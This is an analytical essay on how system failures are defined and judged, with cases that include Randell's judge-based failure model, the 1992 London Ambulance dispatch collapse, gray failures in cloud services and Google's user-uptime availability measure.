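### When the judge is wrong

The reader's mistaken verdict raises a problem for the proposal. Randell accepts that a judge can fail, and that different judges, or the same judge at different times, can reach different verdicts. But if every failure needs a judge, then a judge's failure needs another judge, which could also fail, and so on with no obvious end.

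Koutny and Randell answer with the hierarchy of courts. An appeal court can find that a lower court was wrong, and a still higher court can find the same of the appeal court. Lawyers have worked with this arrangement for centuries without being paralysed by it. This is a good reply to the practical worry, because a legal system stops the series by naming a final court, whose verdict the parties can act on.

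The reply is weaker on whether the verdict is correct, since a final court's decision stands even when it is mistaken. It also relies on a final authority, and most systems, including library computers, don't have one. If an alarm circuit signals a fault, a technician may overrule it, and the manufacturer may overrule the technician. The dispute may then end simply because someone runs out of money.

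A higher-ranking judge can also have less evidence. The librarian's verdict was better than the reader's because she had the full log, not because she held a higher position. Suppose her manager, who has seen only the email, overrules her and declares that the loan is still open. On a strict reading of Randell, we can say only that the manager judged the librarian to have failed. Most people would add that the manager is wrong, because the loan is closed.

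The 2004 taxonomy also needs that addition to tell false alarms from real ones. Randell's proposal can keep the distinction if judges have final authority only over the criterion, while the events remain the same for everyone. His notation suggests this reading, because it includes both a net of what happened and a net of what the judge retains. In a real inquiry, though, nobody has the complete net, and investigators have to infer it from the same kind of evidence the reader has.

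### Designing for a verdict nobody has given yet

A judge who changes the criterion afterwards creates a different difficulty for designers, because it is hard to see what they should build if anyone may judge a system by any standard at any time. The people who built the library's system could make sure that it closed the loan for every returned book, but they could hardly plan for a reader who would later judge it by her fine.

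Koutny and Randell respond that judges must show "a degree of predictability". This is surely right, but it restores part of the role that the proposal had taken from the specification. The obvious way to make a judge predictable is to write down in advance how she will decide. If the document covers every case and she always follows it, designers can ignore her and work from the document. A perfectly predictable judge amounts to a specification, and two such judges with the same log would always agree.

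Randell brought in judges because people cannot list all of a complex system's possible failures beforehand, so he cannot ask for perfect predictability. The words "a degree" allow for something between perfect predictability and none, as in the case of the wheelchair that drove off a subway platform. Its manufacturer could predict what an inspector who had the 1 GHz specification would say. It could not predict the court's ruling with the same confidence, but it could have asked whether a court would think it reasonable to ignore telephone networks in a public place, and it might well have guessed the answer.

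This suggests a more modest use for the proposal. Designers can list the people and bodies likely to judge a system, consider what each would probably count as a failure, and look for easy ways to satisfy more than one of them. The library could cancel any fine charged on the night of a return, which would satisfy the reader and leave the librarian with only the lost £2 to object to. The list won't resolve conflicts between likely judges, but the designers will at least know about them before the system is running.

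### The Ladbroke Grove rail crash

Randell's main real-world example is the collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London in October 1999. A three-car diesel train leaving the city passed a red signal, SN109, and hit an eight-coach high-speed train at a combined speed of 130 miles per hour. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 500. Randell showed a model of it in his 2008 slides. *Visualisation and Analysis of Complex Behaviours using Structured Occurrence Nets* (Li, 2017), a Newcastle doctoral thesis, describes one in more detail.

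Li's model has five nets, one each for the track and signals, the diesel train's driver, the diesel train, the control centre and the high speed train. The signals net contains the four signals the diesel train passed: SN43 at green, SN63 and SN87 at yellow, then SN109 at red. The driver's net contains the emergency brake and his movements of a seven-notch speed control. Li joined the driver's net to the diesel train's with synchronous links because the train responded at once when the driver moved the control. The links between the control centre and the two trains are asynchronous, meaning a sender carries on without waiting for a reply.

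Further links connect the signals to what the driver did. With the five nets side by side, a reader can see that the driver moved the control to its highest notch while the signal was red. In a written account, those two facts could be pages apart. Li thinks this could help an investigator trace the chain of events back to the accident's "cause", a word he puts in quotation marks.

None of the five nets represents a judge, although a public inquiry examined the crash. If the criterion is that a driver must stop at a red signal, the driver failed, and the model contains everything needed to show it. A judge could also hold that a railway fails when it puts up a signal that drivers are likely to misread. Applying that criterion requires knowing how SN109 looked from the cab, but the signals net contains only the colours. The choice of what to include in the nets therefore favours some criteria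 over others. This makes evidence and criterion harder to separate in a real inquiry than in the library example, which stipulated the complete history.

### What the later tools can do

Li wrote SONCraft, a program for drawing and checking these nets. It runs inside Workcraft, a general platform for modelling with graphs. A Workcraft tutorial uses SONCraft to model a road collision, with one net for the traffic light, one for each car, and a synchronous link between the two crash events.

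SONCraft can check whether a set of conditions could all have held at once, so it can test a witness's account. Suppose someone at the library claims to have seen the loan closed while the reader still had the book, which means that a3 and b1 held together. Li's method collects everything that causally precedes those conditions and looks for an event that ended one of them. *Return* precedes a3 and ended b1, so either the witness or the net is wrong. Li reports that the time this check takes grows in proportion to the size of the net.

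Investigators often have several incompatible accounts of what happened, and an ordinary occurrence net can hold only one. Li's extension puts them in a single diagram and tags each part with the accounts it belongs to. If nobody knows whether the scanner or a member of staff closed the loan, the two accounts share every state before the closure, split for the closure itself, and rejoin once the loan is closed. The parts with any one tag must form a valid history on their own, so an investigator cannot combine convenient events from different accounts. *Structured Acyclic Nets* (Alahmadi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this mathematically, using nets in which a state can have several possible pasts as well as several possible futures.

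There is much less evidence that the method helps investigators. In 2008 Randell said that the theory was in place but that much remained to be done to establish its usefulness. Nine years later Li found little research on the question. He and his colleagues had tried SONCraft on various artificial models that they entered by hand, but had not yet connected it to a large investigation database or to automatic monitoring. The Ladbroke Grove model used information that others had published. It shows that the notation can represent a complicated accident, but Li did not compare the notation with other methods or test whether it helped investigators understand the crash better.

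According to Li, work on structured occurrence nets began as an attempt to understand faults, errors and failures, but its main aim now is to make complex behaviour easier for people to follow and for computers to analyse. Alahmadi and colleagues use accident and crime investigation to explain their nets, and say in their introduction that they regard accidents and crimes as types of failure. Few people would dispute that a train crash is a failure, but the dispute over the returned book was entirely about whether anything had failed.

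## A hospital IT project judged a failure and then a success

One of Britain's best-known computer failures happened in the health service, in an ambulance control room, not a hospital. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and took between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. Staff wrote each call on a form and sent it by conveyor belt to colleagues, who checked for duplicates, chose an ambulance and contacted its crew. A national standard allowed three minutes for all this. Managers wanted a computer to track the ambulances, pick the best one for each call and send the crew its instructions, leaving only the most complex cases to people. No other British emergency service had tried to automate so much.

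### Two breakdowns and one "technical" failure

The full system went live at seven in the morning on 26 October 1992. The software needed near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but didn't receive it. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the consequences. As calls came in, the computer lost track of more and more ambulances. It sent several to the same incident, or one that was not the nearest. Irregularities also produced warning messages, which piled up faster than staff could clear them, slowed the system and scrolled off the top of the screen. People still waiting for an ambulance rang again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes. The next afternoon, staff went back to a partly manual method, using printed call details.

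That arrangement lasted until shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, when the system ran out of memory and locked up. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory every time the system sent out an ambulance. The backup server did not take over, because the supplier had set it up only for the paperless version of the system. Staff switched entirely to paper, and the disruption was small because few calls were coming in.

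The inquiry concluded that in October the computer system "did not fail in a technical sense", because overall it did what it was designed to do, although the design had "fatal flaws". It found that the system did fail technically on 4 November. A count of technical failures alone would therefore include the November breakdown, which happened on a quiet night, but leave out the two days of chaos in October. The 2004 taxonomy can count both as failures, because it classes a mistake in the specification as a fault.

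The October verdict was rather generous even by its own standard. When the system went live, 81 reported problems were still unresolved, and the ambulance service had graded two of them severe enough to stop the system working in operation until they were fixed. The inquiry also found errors in the software that chose the ambulances, although it attributed most of the bad choices to wrong information about the vehicles.

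Politicians did not make this distinction. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told the House of Commons that the system "had seriously failed", according to Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary debates. People disagreed mainly about the causes and the harm. Managers blamed crews for misusing the system and said the two days had been unusually busy. The inquiry found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse, and on both days ambulances had carried fewer patients than the October average.

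The number of deaths is uncertain too. *Safety failure*, a page on a Cambridge University website, says the collapse "is believed" to have cost about 20 lives. The inquiry stressed that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. This doesn't prove that the delays caused no deaths, since it can be very hard to tell whether an earlier ambulance would have saved someone, but it is a good reason not to repeat the figure of 20 as fact.

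### How the project became a success

*Lessons from the Failure and Subsequent Success of a Complex Healthcare Sector* (Greenwood, Khajeh-Hosseini and Sommerville, 2010) compares the 1992 project with its 1996 successor. New managers dropped the tight deadline, had the software written in-house, and started with a very simple system that they added to in small steps. Control room staff got a more comfortable room, extra colleagues and the right to veto changes, while ambulance crews helped test and approve equipment. The software now supported people's decisions instead of making them. By September 1996 staff were accepting more radical improvements, and the share of calls dispatched within three minutes rose from 38% to 60%.

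Greenwood and colleagues took these details from a 2005 article by Fitzgerald and Russo, and they treat the outcome as a success without setting a criterion of their own. Out of every 1,000 calls, 220 more went out within the three-minute standard, but 400 still took longer. The new system was a success compared with what came before it, though a patient among those 400 might have disagreed.

Other writers put the success much later, or had not yet seen one. Dalcher's *Disaster in London* said in 1999 that the service had spent most of the previous fourteen years trying to computerize its dispatch and was "still trying". The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Case study 5* credits a system that went live in March 2012, "several attempts later". Perhaps they were judging by the full automation that managers had wanted in 1990, whereas in 1996 a modest system that staff would use was good enough.

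Greenwood and colleagues wanted to show that conflict between groups of people usually causes such failures, and that analysts can find it in advance. In their method, an analyst first lists the stakeholders and how the project would change each one's tasks. The analyst then asks how the changes would affect people's time, skills, values and status, whether existing tensions would make matters worse, and whether people would see the changes as unjust. For example, control room staff might resist a system that made their local knowledge worthless.

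This produced 24 risks. The 1992 project had at least partly dealt with 2 of them, and the 1996 project with 23, but the researchers worked from five published accounts and knew how both projects had ended. They also checked their list against causes of failure named in the same literature, so the complete match is unsurprising. The 1996 project also had more time, new managers and extra staff, and the government put a further £14.8 million into the ambulance service in 1994–95 (Hansard, 1994). Two projects are too few to separate these influences.

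Two risks were counted as dealt with in 1992: that managers would feel they had too little time and money, and that they would lack the will or ability to develop new skills. Managers' fear for their jobs and pressure from above kept both in check, but Greenwood and colleagues point out that this fear also made managers reluctant to report bad news.

### Unmet expectations or lost support

Greenwood and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failed project. In a correspondence failure, the developers deliver the wrong thing on budget and on schedule. In a process failure, they deliver the right thing but miss the budget or the schedule. In an interaction failure, they deliver the right thing on budget and on schedule, but people don't use it. The 1992 project doesn't literally fit any of these definitions, because it was both more than nine months late and badly designed.

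The categories go back to a 1987 survey by Lyytinen and Hirschheim, who defined them more loosely. As Sarosa and Zowghi summarize the original versions in *Recover from information system failure*, a correspondence failure is a mismatch between a system's objectives and how people evaluate it, a process failure can be a project that produces nothing workable, and an interaction failure can involve major problems in use. The ambulance system arguably meets all three definitions. Lyytinen and Hirschheim's fourth category, expectation failure, is a system's inability to meet the expectations of a specific group of stakeholders, and almost every large system fails some group in this way.

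In 1993 Sauer proposed a narrower definition, known as termination failure. He argued that every project has flaws, which the people running it can correct as long as supporters keep providing money and other help. If the flaws accumulate, the supporters may give up. In his view, a system has failed only when its development or operation stops and its supporters are dissatisfied because it no longer serves their interests.

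Sauer's definition makes failures easier to count and date, since people usually notice when a project stops. But it dates the London failure too late. On the morning of 26 October the managers still supported the system, so by this definition it had not yet failed, however long callers were waiting. The callers could not make it a failure by withdrawing their support, because the project had never depended on it.

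Sarosa and Zowghi found a small case in which the two approaches lead to different conclusions. The owner of an Indonesian stone furniture business paid a developer for an online catalogue, which arrived on time and on budget. He never updated it, and he had forgotten how to reply to the emails that came with it. The business had received no orders for months. Even so, he was proud of having a website and happy to keep paying for it, typically $50 to $100 a year. Sarosa and Zowghi call this an interaction failure, but by Sauer's definition it was not a failure, because the owner still supported the catalogue. It was hardly an expectation failure for him either, because he said he had never expected much from it.

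### Sommerville's argument

Sommerville co-wrote the ambulance study. In 2011 he argued that failure "cannot be decided objectively" because specifications have limits, users are indifferent to them and stakeholders want conflicting things.

The ambulance project illustrates each of these. Its specification was very detailed, but the project team did not realise how badly the system would cope with imperfect information about vehicles. The team had hardly consulted the crews about the new way of working, so few crew members can have judged the system by its specification. Managers wanted the computer to send the nearest free ambulance wherever it was based, but crews disliked working in unfamiliar areas and driving further back at the end of a shift.

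Sommerville lists five things that shape a user's judgement: expectations, knowledge and experience, role, context or situation, and authority. He doesn't explain them further, but most are easy to recognize in the control room. After months of problems, many of the staff expected the system to fail. A screen that takes several seconds to fill may be tolerable on a quiet night but unbearable when forty people are waiting. Authority also affects whose judgement has consequences. In 1992, control room staff who thought the system had failed could do little about it, but by 1996 they could veto a change.

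He also concludes that behaviour that was acceptable may become a failure when people start using the system differently, and that nobody can build a system that will never fail, because someone's expectations will always go unmet.

### Do conflicting requirements make failure subjective?

Suppose the computer sends a crew to a patient twelve miles from its base because no free ambulance is nearer. The dispatch meets the managers' requirement but not the crew's requirement to stay near base. Both sides can accept both verdicts, and anyone with a map and the log can check them. The conflict shows that a claim that the dispatch failed is incomplete unless it names a requirement. It does not show that the answer is a matter of opinion once someone has named one. This holds even when requirements are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, as in the later dispute over COMPAS, an American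 risk score.

Greenwood and Sommerville (2011) give a similar example in *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems*. A doctor who follows legal and professional standards may have met her responsibility for a patient's care even if the patient dies, while a doctor who treats a patient unethically may be liable even if the patient survives. The treatment can succeed when judged by the patient's survival and fail when judged by the doctor's conduct, or the reverse, and neither judgement depends on how anyone feels about it.

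His other two reasons are weaker arguments that failure is subjective. Brakes can fail even though most drivers have never read their specification. An incomplete specification is a more serious problem, because it may not cover the case in dispute. Sometimes the system's purpose is enough to settle such a case. For example, ten minutes is too long to leave an emergency call unanswered, even if there is no written limit.

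The difficult cases are those in which nobody had a definite requirement beforehand. A control room worker may realise only after a week that a four-second delay is too long, while her colleague may never mind it. Without an earlier requirement, her judgement partly creates the standard. When people can't meet every requirement, they also have to decide which should prevail, and they can't settle that by checking a log. Sommerville is right about both problems, but they support a narrower claim than his.

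He also exempts control systems and air traffic management, which narrows the claim further. But air traffic controllers have expectations, a role and a context too. If failure were by nature a user's judgement, a good specification would not change that. The exemption makes more sense if he means that people can agree on a criterion for failure for some systems and not for others.

Ambulance dispatch does not fall clearly on either side. It has fixed procedures, a national time standard and a shared purpose, which make it much like air traffic control. But the dispatch system also changed the work of several groups who distrusted one another. Their different interests helped to cause the breakdown in October 1992, but hardly anyone thought the resulting service was acceptable. The case is therefore better evidence for what Greenwood and colleagues say about the causes of failure than for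 Sommerville's claim about its nature.

### Trust as a definition and as a requirement

De Florio (2016) raises the objection in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols* that engineers would need only to make users believe in a system. Sommerville's 2006 textbook defines dependability as users' trust, and the objection is decisive against that definition because a good publicity campaign could raise trust without any change to the code.

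The objection has less force against the 2011 argument, which is about failure and ties the user's judgement to behaviour she has experienced. A publicity campaign would not have persuaded a caller that her phone call had been answered. But the objection still applies to definitions that depend on users' expectations. In the same 2011 text, Sommerville informally defines reliability as the probability that a system delivers services "as expected by the user". Like Chillarege's definition of failure, this would let a supplier improve its figures by teaching users to expect less. The furniture seller's contentment with his unused catalogue suggests that expectation failure has the same weakness.

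In London, distrust also made the ambulance system perform worse, because the system worked only if crews pressed the right buttons in the right order and did not second-guess its choices. The inquiry therefore recommended that any future system have the "total, demonstrable, confidence" of managers and staff, and listed this separately from the requirement that it be fully reliable and have tested backups. Separating the two seems right, since the crews of 1992 had good reasons for their doubts, and trusting the system more would not have corrected its information about where ambulances were.

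### Designing for recovery

Sommerville thinks failures are unavoidable, so he wants designers to make it easier for people to recover from them. He offers four guidelines. Systems should not hide information about their state from users. They should have an emergency mode that lifts normal restrictions but logs every action, so users can be asked to justify what they did. They should hold local knowledge, such as who is responsible for what. And they should keep spare copies of information in different forms, including paper, which people can still read in a power cut.

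The 1992 control room went against much of this advice. On the day the full system went live, managers removed the paper backup and moved staff away from the colleagues they had been solving problems with. The computer's choices replaced much of the crews' and stations' local knowledge. Staff had been correcting the system's mistakes for months, which now became much harder.

Later breakdowns show that even after the system's success, the ambulance service needed people who could take over. In March 2009 the dispatch system crashed for nearly two hours on a busy Saturday night, and staff handled calls manually, using radios and maps. The service denied newspaper claims that up to 25 patients had waited as long as an hour, according to Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009). When a replacement system had problems in June 2011, the control room used paper until technicians could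 switch the old one back on, according to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012). The replacement went live in March 2012. The dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017, "quite spectacularly" in the words of Computer Weekly's *CIO interview*.

Emergency modes conflict with security features, which exist to stop people from doing unusual things. In Sommerville's example, a corrupt file is making a system fail. Deleting it may be the best remedy, but a secure system may not let the user do so. He admits that the right balance is hard to find.

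Recovery matters even when everyone agrees that a system has failed. If a server runs out of memory, people still need a way to carry on without it. But disagreement makes recovery harder. Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011) note in *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* that what seems to be a failure for some users may not affect others, and that automated systems cannot cope alone when a failure is ambiguous. People then have to choose what to restore first. During the October breakdown, someone in the control room cleared the queue of warning messages to make the system faster. The inquiry thought this had probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance on the way.

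## Cloud services that report themselves healthy while users cannot work

The London dispatch system allocated ambulances badly because it had bad information about them. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon can have the same problem with their own machines. They rent out computing from data centres so large that something is nearly always broken, and rely on software to detect the broken parts and move the work elsewhere. This works well when a machine stops completely, but much less well when it keeps running and does its job badly.

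In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues describe such cases from their experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They believe gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, though they don't give a count.

### When the detector and the application disagree

In Huang and colleagues' model, a system provides a service to an application, which may be a program, a person or another system. Inside the system, an observer checks whether the system is failing, and a reactor starts repairs when the observer reports a problem. The application has its own evidence, such as how long its requests take. A gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer still finds it healthy. The researchers call this gap "differential observability".

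| | Observer: healthy | Observer: unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **All applications: healthy** | Working normally, or a minor hidden fault | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| **At least one application: unhealthy** | Gray failure | Recognized failure, such as a crash |

Gray failure is harmful because users have problems that monitoring does not detect, so no repair has begun. For example, the part of a program that handles requests may be stuck while another part keeps sending "heartbeats", regular signals that the program is running. A detector that checks only for heartbeats will report that the program is healthy.

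A detector that reports trouble before any application notices can give engineers time to fix the problem, but responding to a false alarm can itself cause a failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes such a case at Amazon's cloud division on 20 October 2025. Health checks on its load balancers, which spread incoming connections across servers, began to fail because the checking software was using new servers whose network settings had not fully arrived. Automatic safeguards then took load balancers and the servers behind them out of use, even though in some cases they were healthy, and some customers' applications no longer had enough capacity to handle their traffic. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic response.

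### A storage server that kept restarting

In Azure's storage service, a program called the storage manager decides which servers hold customers' data. In one incident, a server ran short of space, but a bug in how the system reported resources prevented the manager from detecting this. The manager kept sending data to the server, which crashed and restarted.

The manager detected the crash but handled it as an ordinary one. Once the server had restarted, the manager counted it as healthy again, although it was still short of space. The manager sent it more data and it crashed again. While the server was malfunctioning, some customers' virtual machines (rented computers that run as software on shared hardware) got errors when they tried to use their disks. This was a gray failure because the manager and the virtual machines both detected a problem during each crash, but only the virtual machines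 detected one after each restart.

A failure detector eventually registered the repeated restarts, classed the server as beyond repair and removed it. The remaining servers then had to hold new copies of its data, which left them with less free space, so more of them ran short and failed in the same way. By the time the storage service detected the wider problem, the failures were cascading from server to server.

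Disk errors on the virtual machines rose some time before the storage service detected anything, and Huang and colleagues think engineers could have prevented the cascade in that interval.

### Unequal evidence or different standards?

The disagreement in the storage incident was over evidence. Nobody thought a server without enough space was working properly, and the manager would have stopped sending data there if it had had the correct figure. In Randell's terms, the manager was a judge with incomplete evidence.

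In another Azure incident, some virtual machines lost most of their network connection, but their heartbeats reached the detector by a route that did not use that connection. The detector reported them healthy, and recovery did not begin until a customer complained.

The definition of gray failure covers more than missing evidence, however, because it requires only that the two verdicts differ, whatever the reason. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues list other definitions that engineers had suggested, including a problem that some people consider a failure and others do not, such as a network losing 2% of its data packets. Two teams can disagree about the same loss because it may hardly affect an overnight backup but badly slow a search engine.

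The same fault can affect some services far more than others. Suppose a data centre has four core switches, and one of them silently drops packets at random. Neighbouring switches treat it as working, so they keep sending traffic through it. A simple website that contacts one server for each request has a one in four chance of using the faulty switch. A search engine that contacts 20 servers for each request and waits for nearly all of them has a chance of 1 − (3/4)²⁰, or 99.7%, of using it at least once. With n switches and m servers, the chance is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ.

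Adding switches, the usual protection against crashes, can make this worse. If each switch has a 1% chance of being in this state, the chance that at least one is bad rises from 3.9% with four switches to 14.9% with sixteen. An engineer who counted only crashes could report a more reliable network while the search engine had more delays.

The website and the search engine receive different service, much as users do in what the 2004 taxonomy calls an inconsistent failure. Anyone with a full record of the packets could confirm what each received. Whether the network failed depends on how much packet loss it was supposed to allow.

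Jeffrey Mogul, an engineer at Google, is credited with distinguishing two kinds of gray failure. Extrinsic failures occur because someone built a poor detector, and intrinsic ones because it is hard to define and measure what the service should achieve. The heartbeat incident was extrinsic, since a detector that tested the network connection would have caught it. The argument over 2% packet loss is intrinsic, since a better detector might measure the loss as 2.1% but could not determine how much loss is too much.

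Huang and colleagues use "intrinsic" a little differently in their paper, for failures that no single component can detect because each has only a partial view of the system. The problem is still a shortage of evidence, and they suggest combining observations from many components to overcome it. In a later talk, also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) said that Azure had since put differential observability to practical use.

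Their definition also doesn't allow for a mistaken application. An application can be a person, so the customer whose cash machine correctly refused her £400 has observed a gray failure under the definition as written. Huang and colleagues presumably wouldn't count her case, since they are concerned with users who are really receiving bad service, but excluding it requires someone to check whether the user is right.

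A gray failure can be hard to distinguish from a false alarm when seen from outside. On 29 September 2026 people began reporting trouble with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, on Downdetector, a site that collects complaints. IBTimes Australia's *Claude Down?* reports that Anthropic's status page showed no new incident, and neither did other monitoring sites. Some of those sites get their information from Anthropic's page, so their agreement is weak evidence. The complaints are weak evidence too, because they could have come from a regional outage, a login fault or people refreshing the page after they saw a hashtag.

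### Measuring availability from the user's side

Google's engineers wanted a measure of availability that reflected what users experienced in services such as Gmail and Drive. The usual choice was the success ratio, the share of requests that succeed. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, object that this ratio gives the most weight to whoever sends the most requests. It also changes when people respond to an outage by retrying or giving up. Artificial test requests, known as probes, avoid these problems, but the engineers had tried for years to make probes resemble real use and had not fully succeeded.

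They decided to treat each user's own requests as probes, and to measure time instead of counting requests:

user-uptime = total uptime of all users ÷ (total uptime of all users + total downtime of all users)

A user's time counts as uptime after a successful request and as downtime after a failed one, in each case until her next request. Suppose one request succeeds at 9.00, the next fails at 9.01 and a third succeeds at 9.04. She has one minute of uptime and three of downtime, so her uptime is 25%, although two of her three requests succeeded. Mukherji (2021), an engineer at Pinterest, used the same percentages to explain the measure there.

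If the gap between two of a user's requests is too long, Google counts the user as inactive and leaves the gap out. It set the limit for each service so that 99% of gaps were shorter, which for Gmail meant 30 minutes.

The formula doesn't define a failed request, so engineers still have to. Hauer and colleagues counted a failure whenever there was any chance that a user might notice it, even if the only effect was a late notification of a new email. Introducing the measure across Google's office applications took about a year, most of it spent deciding which operations to include and whether users could notice when they failed. The published results exclude problems with users' own devices and mobile networks. That is reasonable for engineers who want to repair Google's servers, but a user who can't open her email may not know whether the fault is in Google's servers, her device or her network.

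The results show that the success ratio could mislead. In one large group, 1% of users produced 62% of the requests, so the ratio mostly described their experience. In another case, Gmail seemed to be working unusually badly for a customer organization with more than 100,000 users. A few of them had installed a third-party program to copy their mailboxes. The program couldn't handle large mailboxes and kept retrying, which produced bursts of failed requests, but those users could still read their email. The success ratio fell during the incident, while user-uptime indicated much better availability.

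Sometimes it helped to use both measures. For about three weeks, each measure on its own showed what looked like one long problem with Drive. When engineers plotted the two together, the lines separated on day 18. An attempted fix for the original problem had introduced a second one, and users' software responded to it differently.

A monthly average still hides the shape of an outage. Suppose one service is down for 7.2 hours in a row during a 30-day month, and another is down for 36 seconds in every hour. If people use them steadily, both are available 99% of the time. The windowed form of user-uptime separates them by finding the worst period of each length, from a minute up to the whole month:

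| Period | One long outage | Many short outages |
|---|---|---|
| Worst hour | 0% | 99% |
| Worst day | 70% | 99% |
| Whole month | 99% | 99% |

Hauer and colleagues found a similar contrast between Drive and Hangouts, Google's messaging service. Both had the same availability over a month, but most of Hangouts' downtime came from one episode of about four hours, while Drive had short interruptions throughout. Engineers could improve Hangouts by preventing one kind of incident, but Drive would keep having interruptions every month until they found the cause.

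Google keeps the actual availability figures confidential and rescaled them before publication, so outsiders can compare the curves but can't learn how reliable Gmail was. The evidence for user-uptime consists of simulations and a handful of incidents that Google's own engineers chose. It is good evidence that the measure is less sensitive to retries, but weaker evidence that it matches what users perceive, because testing that would require asking users.

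### Ten users out of a thousand

How available a service appears depends heavily on the measure chosen. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 10 are locked out for a whole month, while the other 990 have no problems and send 1,000 requests each. A central probe reports 100% availability because its test account can log in.

If the locked-out users keep trying for as many hours as the others work, user-uptime is 990/1,000, or 99%. The success ratio, however, depends on how many requests they send. If each sends ten times the normal number, there are 100,000 failures and 990,000 successes, a ratio of 90.8%. If each sends a tenth of the normal number, there are only 1,000 failures and the ratio is 99.9%. The same lockout therefore produces a failure rate about ninety times higher in the first case than in the second.

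User-uptime has a weaker version of this problem. Suppose the 990 users are active for 100 hours each during the month, while the locked-out users try for a total of one hour each and then give up. Total uptime is 99,000 hours and total downtime is 10, so user-uptime is 99.99%. If each locked-out user instead tries once a day, every gap between attempts is longer than Gmail's 30-minute limit, so none of them adds any downtime and user-uptime is 100%. Hauer and colleagues report that changing the limit made little difference to their figures, but a figure for millions of users could easily stay the same when a few of them are no longer counted.

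Even the 99% figure doesn't show who lost service. It would be the same if all 1,000 users had each lost 1% of their working time. The windowed form doesn't help either, because the lockout lasts all month and the worst hour is no worse than any other. Only a separate figure for each user would show that ten people had no service at all.

Whether 99% is acceptable is another question. The provider might reasonably be pleased with it, and the ten users might reasonably cancel their contracts.

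### What a service-level objective settles

Providers and customers often try to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. Mogul and Wilkes explain the terms in *Nines are Not Enough* (2019). A service-level indicator is something engineers can measure, such as the percentage of a month for which a virtual machine is up. A service-level objective (SLO) is a condition on one or more indicators, such as uptime of at least 99.99%. A service-level agreement adds consequences, usually refunds. An objective of 99.99% allows 263 seconds of downtime a month, and one of 99.999% allows 26.3.

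A service level objective (SLO) is an agreed criterion for failure. Once both sides accept it, a customer who is disappointed with 99.99% availability can still complain, but can't claim that the provider broke its promise. The two sides can then concentrate on the evidence of whether the service met the objective.

This works only if they also agree on what "up" means. Mogul and Wilkes ask whether a virtual machine is up once the provider has allocated it, once it is running an operating system, or only when people can reach it from the internet. The difference mattered on 20 February 2026, when a fault at the network company Cloudflare cut off applications hosted by Laravel Cloud. Laravel (2026) listed these applications as unaffected because they "continued to run normally; they were simply unreachable". A shopkeeper whose customers couldn't open her website would probably have said it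 was down.

Downtime thresholds also cause problems. At the time of the Google study, the agreement for its office applications defined downtime as a user error rate above 5%. For the thousand users in the example, whether the month contains any downtime depends on how that rate is calculated. The share of users who get errors is 1%, so by that measure there is no downtime. But if the rate is the share of requests that fail, and the locked-out users send ten times the normal number of requests, spread evenly over the month, the rate is 9.2% and the whole month counts as downtime. A threshold also gives the same result for an error rate of 5.1% as for one of 99%, as Hauer and colleagues point out.

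Mogul and Wilkes list several other things that a simple uptime objective misses. Such an objective treats an hour's outage on Black Friday the same as an hour's outage on a quiet day in March, though a retailer would consider the first one worse. It also doesn't distinguish many short interruptions from one long one. Software that takes a long time to restart copes badly with frequent brief outages, while a person at a cash machine might prefer an extra 15-second wait to a second trip. A slow service may also be much better than none, which is hard to express in an objective that a provider either meets or misses.

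Contracts usually set low service targets because providers want to pay refunds only for rare and serious failures. Few customers would be happy with a service that only just met those targets. Providers often have stricter internal targets, which they don't usually publish, so a service can fail by the provider's own standard and still satisfy the contract.

Some objectives also depend on how customers behave. A provider can't sensibly guarantee a fast network to someone who floods it with traffic. Mogul and Wilkes suggest that each side should state what it expects of the other, and that the provider's commitment should apply only if the customer has met the provider's expectations. This could make many disputes fairer, but it also gives the two sides more to dispute. If one customer's traffic slows down another customer's service, the second customer may be unable to prove it.

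Mogul and Wilkes advise customers not to trust a provider to report whether it is meeting its own objectives, because the two sides have different interests. They wrote this as employees of a provider, which makes the advice more persuasive. Independent records exist. For example, *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) collects failure reports from both users and operators so that it does not depend on either. Providers tend to publish accounts of only large events. AWS promises a public summary when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets a further condition, such as affecting a significant percentage of a service's resources. An outage that affected ten users in a thousand might well not qualify.

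### Two outages in 2025

Even a very large outage can be missing from the official status page at first. According to Google's explanation of its outage of 12 June 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers had added code two weeks earlier that did not handle errors properly, and a policy change triggered it at about 10.45 that morning, California time. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Google, reports that the visible disruption began at around 11.00 and was mostly over by 1.40 in the afternoon.

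According to the copy of Google's account kept by Ventrata, a customer, Google posted its first public report about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes such reports. GitLab's *Incident Review* says GitLab's own monitoring caught all of its affected services, so it did not have to rely on Google's status page. Smaller customers without such monitoring had less information. The incident may not have been a gray failure in the strict sense, because a public status page is not the detector that starts repairs, and Google's engineers could have known about the crashes long before they could publish anything.

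An Australian telephone outage fits the definition better. On 18 September 2025 the telecommunications company Optus took a firewall offline during an upgrade. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) explains that ordinary calls automatically took another route, but calls to the emergency number, 000, did not. In documents released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, Optus said that normal calls were connecting, national call volume looked unremarkable and no alarm had sounded.

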